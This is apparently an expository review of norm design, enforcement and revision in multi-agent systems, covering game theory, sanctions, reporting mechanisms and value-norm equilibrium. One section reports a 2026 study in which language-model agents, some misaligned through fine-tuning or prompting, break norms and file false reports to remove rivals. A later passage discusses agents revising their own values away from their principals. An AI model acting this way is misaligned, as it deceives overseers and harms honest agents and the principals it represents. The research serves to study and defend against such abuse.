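Without the norm, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which the players show different sides. With the norm, those moves no longer work, and the equilibria are the two outcomes in which the sides match. The sanction makes the violation impossible, so it acts as regimentation here. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) separates sanctions from regimentation more clearly. In that paper, a regimenting norm sends a forbidden move back to the state where it started, while a sanctioning norm allows the move and adds a fine to the state it leads to.

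If the norms leave no equilibrium at all, they meet the definition trivially, because it requires every equilibrium to satisfy the policymaker's wishes. This can happen because Bulling and Dastani's agents can't choose at random. For example, suppose two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. This game has no equilibrium without random choice. The policymaker should also check that at least one equilibrium exists.

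The check also takes a lot of computation. In *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016), the longer journal version, Bulling and Dastani place its complexity at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which most computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. To show that given norms fail, a program has to find a bad outcome and then rule out every profitable change of strategy. Searching for norms that work adds another layer of search. The method therefore suits small models of a few critical interactions better than models of a whole city.

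A policymaker can change a game with rewards as well as fines. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) studies reward schemes that make a chosen property hold in some or all of a game's equilibria. If the property holds in only some equilibria, the policymaker still has to hope that the agents settle on one of those, as with the factories.

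Someone with no power to fine or forbid can sometimes steer agents by promising money. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two users choosing between a fast and a slow server. A user alone on the fast server gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share a server, each gets half of what a lone user would get there. An outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast server, and promises the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first user now does better on the fast server and the second does better on the slow one. They therefore choose different servers, and the outsider pays nothing because neither promise comes due.

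In general, to make each agent choose its part of an outcome, the outsider must pay the sum, over all agents, of the most that each could gain by deviating alone. This payment is zero exactly when the outcome is already an equilibrium. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a player gets 6 from mutual cooperation and 9 from defecting alone, securing cooperation costs 3 per player in every round. The outsider must also be able to see what the agents choose, and the agents must trust the outsider's promise.

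### Agents who hide what obedience costs them

A policymaker may not know what agents want. Wu and colleagues criticise Bulling and Dastani's framework for this reason, saying it treats each agent's preferences as public information. The objection is slightly too strong, because the norms have to work for every combination of preferences on a list, and the policymaker need not know which combination the agents actually have. But somebody still has to write the list, and if it is long, there may be no norms that work for every combination on it.

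Wu and colleagues instead ask the agents, and pay them in a way that makes honesty worthwhile. Their method is a procurement auction, in which the policymaker buys restrictions on the agents' actions. Each agent reports how much it loses per forbidden action. The policymaker doesn't know the true cost x but does know how likely each possible cost is, which a density f and a cumulative distribution F describe. The program replaces each reported cost with a "virtual cost",

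λ(x) = x + F(x)/f(x),

and selects the social law whose value most exceeds the total virtual cost.

Suppose keeping a delivery robot out of a corridor is worth 10 to a building's owner, and the cost to the robot's operator is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. The virtual cost of a reported cost x is then 2x, so the owner buys the restriction if the operator reports 5 or less. The owner pays 5, the highest report they would accept. An operator whose true cost is 3 gains 2 by reporting it honestly. Reporting 4 would bring the same payment, and reporting 6 would lose the deal.

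The mechanism guarantees that honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others report, and that no agent expects to lose by taking part. It also gives the policymaker the highest expected profit (the value of the law minus the payments) of any mechanism that meets comparable conditions.

The most profitable choice for the owner is not always the best one for society. If the operator's cost is 6, the restriction would create more value than it destroys, but the owner doesn't buy it. To win over that operator, the owner would have to overpay all those with lower costs. A public authority might accept a lower profit to adopt more of the worthwhile restrictions.

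The guarantees also depend on the policymaker knowing the right probabilities, on independent costs, and on each agent losing the same amount for every forbidden action. Although Wu and colleagues call their laws self-enforcing, the guarantee covers only the choice between joining and staying out. An operator who has already received 5 still saves 3 by sending the robot through the corridor. Unless the building blocks the corridor, the owner needs to detect violations and withhold the money, and so must again calculate whether operators will comply.

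### Norms that agents keep of their own accord

Some norms need little enforcement because, once most people follow them, nobody benefits from breaking them. For example, a driver gains nothing by keeping left where everyone else keeps right. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) searches for such norms using evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once a majority has adopted it, no agent can do better with an alternative.

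Their program monitors simulated cars and treats each new type of conflict as a game. It generates several norms for the game, gives different norms to different cars, and records how well each norm performs. A car gets 0 for a collision, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for moving on safely. Cars then switch towards the more successful norms.

Suppose half the cars never give way and the other half give way to a car on their right. Morales and colleagues' formula gives the never-give-way norm a fitness of 0.25 and the give-way norm a fitness of 0.6, so the average is 0.425. The share of cars that follow a norm changes by that share times the difference between the norm's fitness and the average. The share that follow the give-way norm therefore grows to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425) = 0.5875, or about 59% of cars.

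In 1,000 simulations, the program took an average of 54 rounds to settle and identified 64 types of encounter. Where one of two cars had to stop, the cars always agreed on a side, giving way to the right in 49% of cases and to the left in 51%. Where both had to stop, they always adopted a norm of stopping, and in traffic jams they always learned to queue.

The near-even split between left and right shows that either side can be a stable norm, so stability doesn't identify a single correct one. The policymaker can choose a side and announce it, sparing drivers from having to learn it through collisions.

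The results are less clear for cars following another car at a distance. According to the paper's text, these cars adopt a norm to stop and keep a gap in 90% of cases, but its table gives 10%. With these rewards, a car does better by driving on if the risk of a crash is below 30%, so a dangerous norm can be stable. Since stability only means that agents will keep a norm, the policymaker still has to judge whether the norm is desirable.

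The fitness formula also multiplies each norm's average payoff by that norm's share of the population, which the standard formula doesn't do. This favours norms that are already common and could stop a better but rare norm from spreading. The give-way norms are stable without this advantage, because a car that breaks one while everyone else follows it either crashes or stops unnecessarily.

### Three ways to enforce a norm

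When a norm does need enforcing, the policymaker can build a barrier, punish violations centrally, or let members punish each other.

| | Regimentation | Central sanctions | Sanctions by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Building and maintaining the barrier | Monitoring and punishment, which grow with the society | Members' time, and checks on their reports |
| Autonomy | Agents can't break the norm, even for a good reason | Agents can break it and accept the penalty | Agents can break it but depend on their neighbours' judgement |
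| Typical failure | Blocks justified exceptions and can't reach conduct outside the system | Misses violations when the authority is overloaded | Nobody bothers to punish, or members punish their rivals |

Yan and colleagues argue that a central authority becomes impractical in large, widely distributed systems, and that central authorities usually rely on regimentation, which limits autonomy. Regimentation makes most sense where a violation would do irreversible harm and agents rarely have a good reason to break the norm.

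Agents who punish others need a reason to do it properly. Yan and colleagues extended a programming language for norms so that sanctions are separate rules with their own conditions. In their example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and there is no emergency, she owes a fine, and Bob then has two seconds to collect it. If Bob does nothing, the sanction is his removal from the system.

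Yan and colleagues apply the language to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt. If a valve keeps pouring the wrong amount, the agent in charge of the filling station makes it correct its estimate of the flow, and after three consecutive failures makes it clean itself. After five failures, the plant stops sending orders to that station and calls a person to repair it. Most of these sanctions fix the cause of the violation, which a fine would not do. They leave testing in the real plant to future work.

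Halpern and colleagues deal with the cost of monitoring by paying members in scrip, a currency that works only inside the system, to watch one another. The scrip comes from fees for using the system's services. If it came from fines, there would be nothing to pay monitors with when everyone complied, and they would stop watching. In some cases, the mechanism achieves perfect monitoring, and no agent violates a norm in equilibrium.

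### Sanctions, messages and hints

Peers can also enforce norms with disapproval. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024), Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh compared reactions in a simulated pandemic. Each society had 100 agents, 30 of them initially infected, who moved between home, a park, a café and a clinic. The norm prohibited infected agents from staying in public places. The agents used reinforcement learning, with rewards such as +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a forced quarantine.

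In one society, nobody reacted to violations, and in another, healthy agents could only force violators into quarantine. The other three combined quarantine with expressed emotions, explicit warnings, or hints such as a cold attitude. Tzeng and colleagues kept the total amount of communication equal across the four societies where agents reacted. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Society | Infected | Died | Vaccinated | Infected agents who stayed home |
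|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 13.3% | 41.0% | 82.4% | 61% |
| Quarantine only | 2.7% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 96% |
| Quarantine and emotions | 3.8% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 95% |
| Quarantine and warnings | 3.0% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 95% |
| Quarantine and hints | 0.2% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 99% |

The society with hints did best on every measure, although its agents forced others into quarantine less often than those in the quarantine-only society. Its agents also adopted vaccination as a norm without anyone imposing it.

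These numbers don't isolate the effect of hints. The agents who received hints could also feel guilt or pleasure about their own conduct, while those who received warnings could not. A fair comparison would need a society with both warnings and guilt. Each hint was also just a number, worth 30% of a real sanction, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would understand a hint such as a cold look. Tzeng and colleagues also assumed that all communication was honest.

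By 2026, researchers were testing enforcement on language models, where soft methods did worse. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, models shared a fishing ground and generally cooperated until one greedy outsider joined. The fish then ran out within two or three rounds, despite social pressure. A majority vote that immediately returned the offender's catch to the common stock worked, improving results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. The vote also removes the gain from the violation directly, so there is no need to set a deterrent fine.

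### AI agents that turn enforcement against their rivals

The assumption of honest communication fails badly in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), by Ye and Steinhardt. They ran language models in three competitive settings for 15 rounds each. Marketing agents wrote social media posts to win the votes of simulated users, chatbots competed to give the preferred answer to a request, and fishing companies shared a lake. The norms came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising standards and the United Nations code for responsible fishing, and the agents received them in plain language.

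Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by training a model, Qwen3-NEXT-80B, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They made others by prompting the same model to win at all costs, in some cases with a hint or a direct instruction to misuse the reporting system.

Any agent could report another. Under the simplest mechanism, every report removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run. Bad agents broke the norms more often than good ones and also filed false reports against competitors. Among the marketers and chatbots, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed these false reports without any instruction to abuse the system, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly.

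In the fishing setting, the same type of trained agent mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by self-interest, since a marketer gains from removing any rival, while a fishing company gains most from removing whoever is taking too many fish. Agents with a direct motive to report honestly may therefore need less checking.

They then tried four better mechanisms:

- **Checked:** a small language model examines each report before anyone is removed.
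- **Backfire:** the same check applies, but an agent whose report fails it is removed.
- **RepVote:** each agent has a reputation, and a check takes place only when the combined reputation of those reporting a target is high enough.
- **EscRepVote:** false reports also damage reputation more than accurate ones improve it, and each further false report does more damage than the last.

Under EscRepVote, an agent with v accurate and f false reports has the reputation

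ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k · (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets the severity. Everyone starts at 2/3, which is just enough for a single report to trigger a check. With k at 3, one false report lowers this to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. An agent that files ten accurate and ten false reports ends up at about 0.07. Under RepVote it would keep a reputation of 0.52, so it could hide its abuse among honest reports.

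Ye and Steinhardt score each mechanism by how well it removes violators while sparing agents who obey. Random removal scores 1, and higher scores are better. The table gives the scores for two of the four types of bad agent, averaged over eight runs per setting.

| Mechanism | Trained: marketing | Trained: chatbots | Trained: fishing | Told to abuse reports: marketing | Told to abuse reports: chatbots | Told to abuse reports: fishing |
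|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire works very well against agents that constantly file false reports, because they soon remove themselves. Against the trained chatbots it does worse than random removal, since it also removes good agents who make an honest mistake. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, and in 8 of them it needed less checking than Checked. A platform owner who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect would do better with EscRepVote.

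The study has several limits. Real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, and few societies have as many offenders as law-abiding members. GPT-5 mini, a language model, judged which agents had really broken a norm, and its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge for 81% to 89% of agents. Ye and Steinhardt also did not test whether a clever offender could deceive the model that checks the reports.

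The study shows that part of the framework works on agents far more complicated than simulated cars. Ye and Steinhardt stated norms in ordinary language, enforced them based on agents' outward behaviour, and improved the results by changing only the enforcement rules. But their scores measure how accurately a mechanism removes violators, not whether the threat of removal makes agents obey, so the experiment does not test the compliance calculation.

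The calculation may not carry over directly to AI agents. Ye and Steinhardt note that language models don't behave like the rational agents of classical mechanism design, and found that false reporting did not clearly increase when more agents competed. Kolt (2026) argues more broadly that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

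Sanctions depend on an ability that an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls normative competence. An agent with this ability can detect a sanction, work out which behaviour caused it, and change its future behaviour. A software agent that forgets each session can't learn from a fine it received in the previous one. The policymaker can still fine the agent's principal, who can retrain the agent, give it new instructions or switch it off.

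### Try the norms on cautious and reckless agents

A policymaker can look for some of these problems before enacting any norms. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) presents a program that shows how agents with different attitudes would act under the same norms. A safe agent prefers actions that the norms explicitly permit. A normal agent also avoids violations but puts a short plan first. A risky agent ignores the norms and takes the shortest route to its goal.

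The example is a mining robot on a grid of nine locations, each with a low, medium or high risk. The robot has to collect gold, silver and iron, and a norm requires it to do so in that order. A normal robot must also avoid high-risk locations, and a safe robot must avoid medium-risk ones as well. In one scenario, the safe robot needs 14 steps, the normal robot 12 and the risky robot 7.

The map also shows how many steps each rule adds. A robot that followed only the required order would need 10 steps, so the order adds three. Avoiding high-risk locations adds another two, and avoiding medium-risk locations two more. The policymaker can use these numbers in the compliance calculation. If each step is worth 1 to the robot's operator and inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the penalty for ignoring the order must be at least 12.

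In another scenario, a norm is too strict. The silver is in a medium-risk location, so the safe robot collects the gold and then waits forever. The normal robot collects the silver too but can't reach the iron. A policymaker who saw this could add an exception, or let a human controller change the robot's attitude in an emergency. The program simulates such changes and evaluates each past action by the attitude the robot had at the time.

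The program is fast enough to try out many variants. Plans for the mining scenario took less than three seconds, and those in another domain took about 7 to 16 seconds. Six people tried the interface and rated their understanding of the plans at 4.5 out of 5. Glaze and Inclezan did not test whether policymakers write better norms with it.

It also simulates one agent at a time, so it cannot show how agents would treat each other. It can show what an agent would gain by violating a norm, but not which fine would prevent the violation, because its risky agent ignores a norm whatever the penalty. To test a norm that relies on reports from peers, a policymaker would need to simulate many agents together and add a fourth attitude, in which an agent reports its rivals whether or not they have done anything wrong.

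## Monitor the society and revise the norms

A norm system that suits a society today can stop working later. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vaccination requirement that stays in force after the pandemic ends. New members may rank their values differently from the people the policymaker surveyed, and existing members may change their minds. New technology or legislation can make a norm pointless, and the policymaker's own objectives may change too.

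### Broken norms and norms that do not help

Suppose a city lowers a speed limit and the number of accidents stays the same. The city can't determine from the accident figures alone whether drivers are ignoring the limit or obeying it and still crashing. If they are ignoring it, the city can enforce it better or find out why they reject it. If they are obeying it, a higher fine will achieve nothing, and the city needs a different norm.

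Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two by recording whether each agent obeyed the norm and whether its behaviour served the objective:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeyed | The norm allows what it should | The norm is too weak or addresses the wrong behaviour |
| Agent disobeyed | The norm forbids harmless or useful behaviour | The norm forbids the right thing but did not prevent it |

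If many cases fall in the top right cell, the policymaker should consider a stricter or different norm. If many fall in the bottom left, a weaker norm may be better. If many fall in the bottom right, the norm's content is sound and the policymaker should look at enforcement.

### Learn from a running society

Researchers at Utrecht University have built programs that revise norms while a society is running. *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, presents the first, which manages simulated traffic in a German city with 450 streets. One car in ten drives itself. The council can require these cars to use one of two navigation services, and can require junctions to use adaptive lights, fixed lights or priority signs. It can also leave either unregulated, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 norm systems. The best one may depend on the time of day and the weather,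 so the program chooses a norm system for each of four contexts, from 12⁴ = 20,736 possible configurations.

The council's objectives are that the average trip takes less than 2.5 times the ideal time and that there are fewer than four accidents a day. The program records whether the city meets these objectives, and whether cars obey each norm, break it, or are not subject to it. It feeds the records into a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. The network can estimate, for example, how likely the city is to meet its objectives on a stormy night when cars follow the adaptive navigation service.

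The program waits until new data hardly change these estimates. If the city is still too unlikely to meet its objectives, the program turns to the context with the worst results and asks up to three questions about each norm:

1. Does the city do better without the norm? If so, the program drops or relaxes it.
2. If not, does the city do better when agents break the norm than when they obey it? If so, the program relaxes it to allow the useful behaviour.
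3. If obedience helps, are agents more likely to have broken the norm or obeyed it when the city misses its objectives? If they broke it, the program strengthens or alters the norm. If they obeyed it, the norm may not be the cause, so the program leaves it alone or strengthens it.

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested two versions of the program on 84 configurations. One applies these questions to every norm, while the other first checks overall compliance, then revises one category of norm at a time. The table compares both versions with three searches that ignore the evidence about norms.

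| Configurations good enough to stop at | Average steps without the evidence | Steps when revising every norm | Steps when revising one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 84 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 8 of 84 | 22.4 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| 2 of 84 | 77.1 | 64.9 | 79.7 |

The evidence saved many steps when several configurations were good enough, but hardly any when only two were, because those two differed greatly from the rest and the program tries small changes first. Even with those two, the city's probability of meeting its objectives averaged only 0.54. The program can only find the best of the norms it has, so somebody has to supply better ones.

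### Change the fine and keep the rule

A year later, the same researchers turned to sanctions in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019). They simulated a two-lane ring road with a speed limit of either 3 or 8 metres per second (about 11 or 29 km/h) and a speeding fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3. Three types of driver liked to go fast and would pay a fine of up to 2, up to 1, or nothing to do so, while a fourth type preferred to drive slowly. The city's goals were short trips and few stationary cars.

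The probability of meeting the objectives, P(O), depends on how often drivers break the limit:

P(O) = P(O | obey) · P(obey) + P(O | break) · P(break).

If the city wants to raise this probability to a target τ, the share of violations has to change by

Δ = (τ − P(O)) / (P(O | break) − P(O | obey)).

Suppose the city meets its objectives in 90% of the records where drivers obey the limit and 50% of those where they break it. With a fine of 1, half the records are violations, so P(O) is 0.7. To reach 0.8, the share of records with violations must change by 0.1/(−0.4) = −0.25, from 50% to 25%. If the four types of driver are equally common, a fine of 2 leaves only one type willing to pay, so the program chooses 2. A fine of 3 would deter everybody, which is more than the target requires. If violations were associated with better results, the formula would give an increase in violations, and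 the program would lower the fine.

This method needed 5.0 steps on average to find a good set of fines for four traffic conditions. A simpler version, which estimates only whether violations should rise or fall, needed 14.7. Dell'Anna and colleagues compare these figures with an average of 92.4 steps for three searches that ignore the evidence. That average exaggerates the gain, because one of the three searches took 209 steps and the best took 31.5. The method still beat the best of them in all six combinations of speed limit and driver population. Needing fewer steps would matter more on a real road than in a simulator, because each step means announcing new fines and waiting for enough data to judge them.

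The probabilities describe correlations, which can mislead the program. Nobody can speed in a traffic jam, so drivers obey the limit most reliably when traffic is at its worst. A program that used only this pattern could treat obedience as a cause of jams and lower the fine. The network reduces this risk by separating records by traffic density and by whether an obstacle blocks the road, but jams have other causes. A city could test the effect of the fine by setting different fines at random on similar roads.

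The method also assumes perfect monitoring and knowledge of what each type of driver would pay. A policymaker in an open society may have neither.

### Revise a norm from records alone

The 2022 study drops the assumption about preferences and treats vehicles as black boxes. Each record is one vehicle's journey along ten kilometres of motorway. A journey counts as good if it takes under 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions always stay below 100 grams per second. The program receives each journey's label, "good" or "bad", but not the rule that determines it.

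The method starts from the current norm and generates variants by changing the speed limit, where it begins and ends, and which vehicles it covers. It then picks the variant that best separates good journeys from bad ones. Because it accepts some errors, it avoids the heaviest computation involved in synthesising norms exactly from data.

Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 trials, each with a random speed limit and 1,500 vehicles. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norm. The table shows how the same journeys would count, on average, under the original and revised norms.

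| Journeys | Original norm | Revised norm |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient and good | 50% | 48% |
| Obedient and bad | 44% | 18% |
| Disobedient and good | 3% | 4% |
| Disobedient and bad | 4% | 30% |
| Sorted correctly | 54% | 78% |

Most of the original limits were too weak. Strengthening them raised the accuracy to 75%, whereas weakening them raised it only to 56%.

The gain was much smaller on new journeys from a simulation without any norm, where accuracy rose from 50% to 59%. The program had partly fitted quirks in its records. With any norm fitted to records, drivers may also behave differently once it is in force.

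The records can even lead the program to revise a norm in the wrong direction. Suppose a speed limit is so low that it causes a jam. Every driver then obeys the limit and still has a bad journey, so the program can only propose a stricter limit, although the road needs a higher one. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data under several different norms, and possibly under none.

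A policymaker may also prefer a small revision to the most accurate one. In their earlier work on the complexity of revision, Dell'Anna and colleagues consider a norm that people accept but that fails its objective. A minimal change could repair the norm while keeping most of what people agreed to.

### Value-norm equilibrium

The Utrecht programs take the objectives as given, so they would not detect if members stopped caring about them. Ajmeri and colleagues instead propose monitoring the relation between norms and values. A society is in value-norm equilibrium when members can follow the norms and act on their values at the same time. This is different from a Nash equilibrium.

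A society can move closer to this state through norm revision, in which the organisation changes its norms, and through value reflection, in which members reconsider their own values. Members may change how they rank their values or how strongly they hold them, or become aware of a preference that had never come up before.

Ajmeri and colleagues list six types of misalignment:

| What conflicts | Example |
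|---|---|
| A member's action and that member's values | A person gets vaccinated despite religious principles against it |
| A member's action and a norm | A person wears no mask during a pandemic |
| A member's values and a norm | A person opposes mandatory vaccination |
| A member's values and the society's values | A lung patient works with people who wear no masks |
| A norm and the society's values | A vaccination requirement outlasts the pandemic |
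| A norm and the society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

Compliance figures would miss several of these. The person who gets vaccinated even though it violates their principles counts as compliant, and so does anyone who obeys only for fear of a fine.

The proposal also includes two tipping points. At the first, a shift in values triggers a revision of the norms. For example, members may lose confidence that the organisation can keep them safe and stop following its rules, which forces it to act. At the second, a norm permanently changes values, as when people quickly adopt a rule and come to care about what it protects. An organisation that knew how close it was to either point could decide whether to revise or keep a norm before a crisis forced the decision.

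Speed matters as well. Norms that lag behind events lose people's trust, but if norms change too often, members can't coordinate around them.

This is a research agenda. Ajmeri and colleagues report no experiments, and they leave measuring misalignment and locating the tipping points to future work. For now, a policymaker can use the six types as a checklist but has no numerical threshold for deciding when to act.

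### A mask rule that most passengers ignore

Suppose a railway requires masks and only 20% of passengers wear them. This fits the last type in the list, but the label doesn't explain why people ignore the rule. There are at least six possible reasons, and they require different responses.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers don't know the rule or have no mask with them | More people wear masks at stations that post notices and hand them out | Keep the rule and supply masks |
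| Passengers expect no penalty | More people wear masks on trains with inspectors | Inspect more often or raise the fine |
| Passengers follow each other | Wearing varies widely between similar carriages, and many say they would join in if others did | Enforce strictly for a short time, one line after another |
| The rule covers too much | People ignore it in empty carriages but follow it in full ones | Limit it to crowded trains |
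| The danger has passed | Infections are low, and wearing fell as they fell | Repeal the rule or tie it to the infection rate |
| Passengers value comfort above protecting others | They know the rule, believe masks work and still object | Reconsider the ranking of values, or reserve carriages for mask wearers |

Several of these may be true at once. The railway should first check whether masks still prevent enough illness to justify a rule, because better enforcement of a useless norm only adds costs. It needs medical evidence from elsewhere, because so few passengers wear masks that its own records contain little data on what happens when they comply, and those who do may be unusually careful in other ways.

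If the rule is still worth having, the railway could put inspectors on randomly chosen lines for two weeks. If mask wearing rises to 70% on those lines and stays at 20% on the others, weak enforcement explains much of the problem. If it rises only to 25%, the railway should look at the other explanations before raising the fine. If mask wearing quickly falls back to 20% after the inspectors leave, passengers were probably avoiding fines. If most passengers keep wearing masks, they may have been waiting for others to start, or the rule may have changed what they value. Interviews could help distinguish these last two explanations.

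The Utrecht programs would handle this case less well, because each can make only certain kinds of revision. If masks help but most passengers don't wear them, the first program would strengthen or alter the rule, perhaps by requiring better masks, and people would ignore that rule too. The second would raise the fine, and neither would hand out masks unless somebody added that option.

### Whether to change members' values

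When passengers understand a rule and still reject it, the railway can change the rule or try to change the passengers' minds. Ajmeri and colleagues want societies to be able to do both, and explicitly include "influencing the values" of members. They argue that an organisation that only revises its norms would have to keep changing them to suit its members' preferences, including passing or eccentric ones. If members never reconsider their values, the organisation can deal with lasting conflicts only by making its norms more rigid or more complicated.

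They also propose safeguards. A software agent would begin to reflect only under set conditions, such as repeatedly finding no course of action that satisfies both its values and the norms. It would consult its principal when necessary. Any change in its values would show in its decisions and explanations, so that others could audit it. These safeguards are meant to keep people involved and to preserve autonomy and a variety of values.

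The objection from autonomy is that norms are supposed to serve people's values, and changing those values to fit the norms reverses the relationship. A policymaker who can adjust both norms and values will be tempted to adjust whichever is easier. Alignment improves either way, so a better score is no longer evidence that the policymaker is serving the members rather than reshaping their values. A platform could keep an unpopular rule, persuade its users to accept it, and report better alignment.

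The problem is more direct with software agents, because an agent is supposed to represent its principal's values, and one that revises them to fit the norms starts to represent the organisation instead. Requiring agents to consult the principal "when necessary" does not specify who decides when it is necessary. Building reflection into agents also departs from the idea that the policymaker chooses norms and leaves the agents' reasoning alone.

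Defenders can reply that norms affect values anyway, and that persuasion is an ordinary part of politics. People who grow up with smoke-free restaurants, for example, may come to prefer them, whether or not the legislature intended this. This is a good defence of open argument that members are free to reject, but it does not justify covert influence or agents that change their values without their principals' approval. A policymaker who campaigns for a norm should measure values beforehand and publish the norm's alignment with both the old and the new values, so that readers can see how much of the improvement came from changing people's minds.

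### When to tolerate disobedience

Ajmeri and colleagues think a society can do well enough close to equilibrium, without perfect alignment, and that some disobedience may even be desirable. A single violation may mean nothing, but repeated violations together with open objections suggest that a norm no longer fits. The researchers propose letting members test a norm by deliberately breaking it when the risk is low, the violation promotes a value, and the members justify it. The activists who post banned pictures about breast self-examination already do something similar.

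In most conditions on the ring road, with a limit of 3 metres per second and mostly cautious drivers, the city reached its target only if some drivers broke the limit. When there were few cars and an obstacle, the share of violations had to be between 9% and 17%. A policymaker might have taken full compliance for success, even though it would have missed the target.

This is still a poor reason to keep such a limit. Drivers who obey it lose time while others pay to go faster, and the road works only if somebody breaks the rules. The program left this in place because it could change only the fine, but a council with the same figures could raise the limit.

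Disobedience can also harm people who have no say in it, such as a lung patient on a train full of passengers without masks. If enough people see others ignore a norm, they may abandon it too, even if it was worth keeping. Tolerance is therefore safest where a violation does little harm and the policymaker can easily reverse the decision. The railway could suspend fines in empty carriages for a month, ask passengers without masks for their reasons, and set a date for deciding whether to write the exception into the rule.
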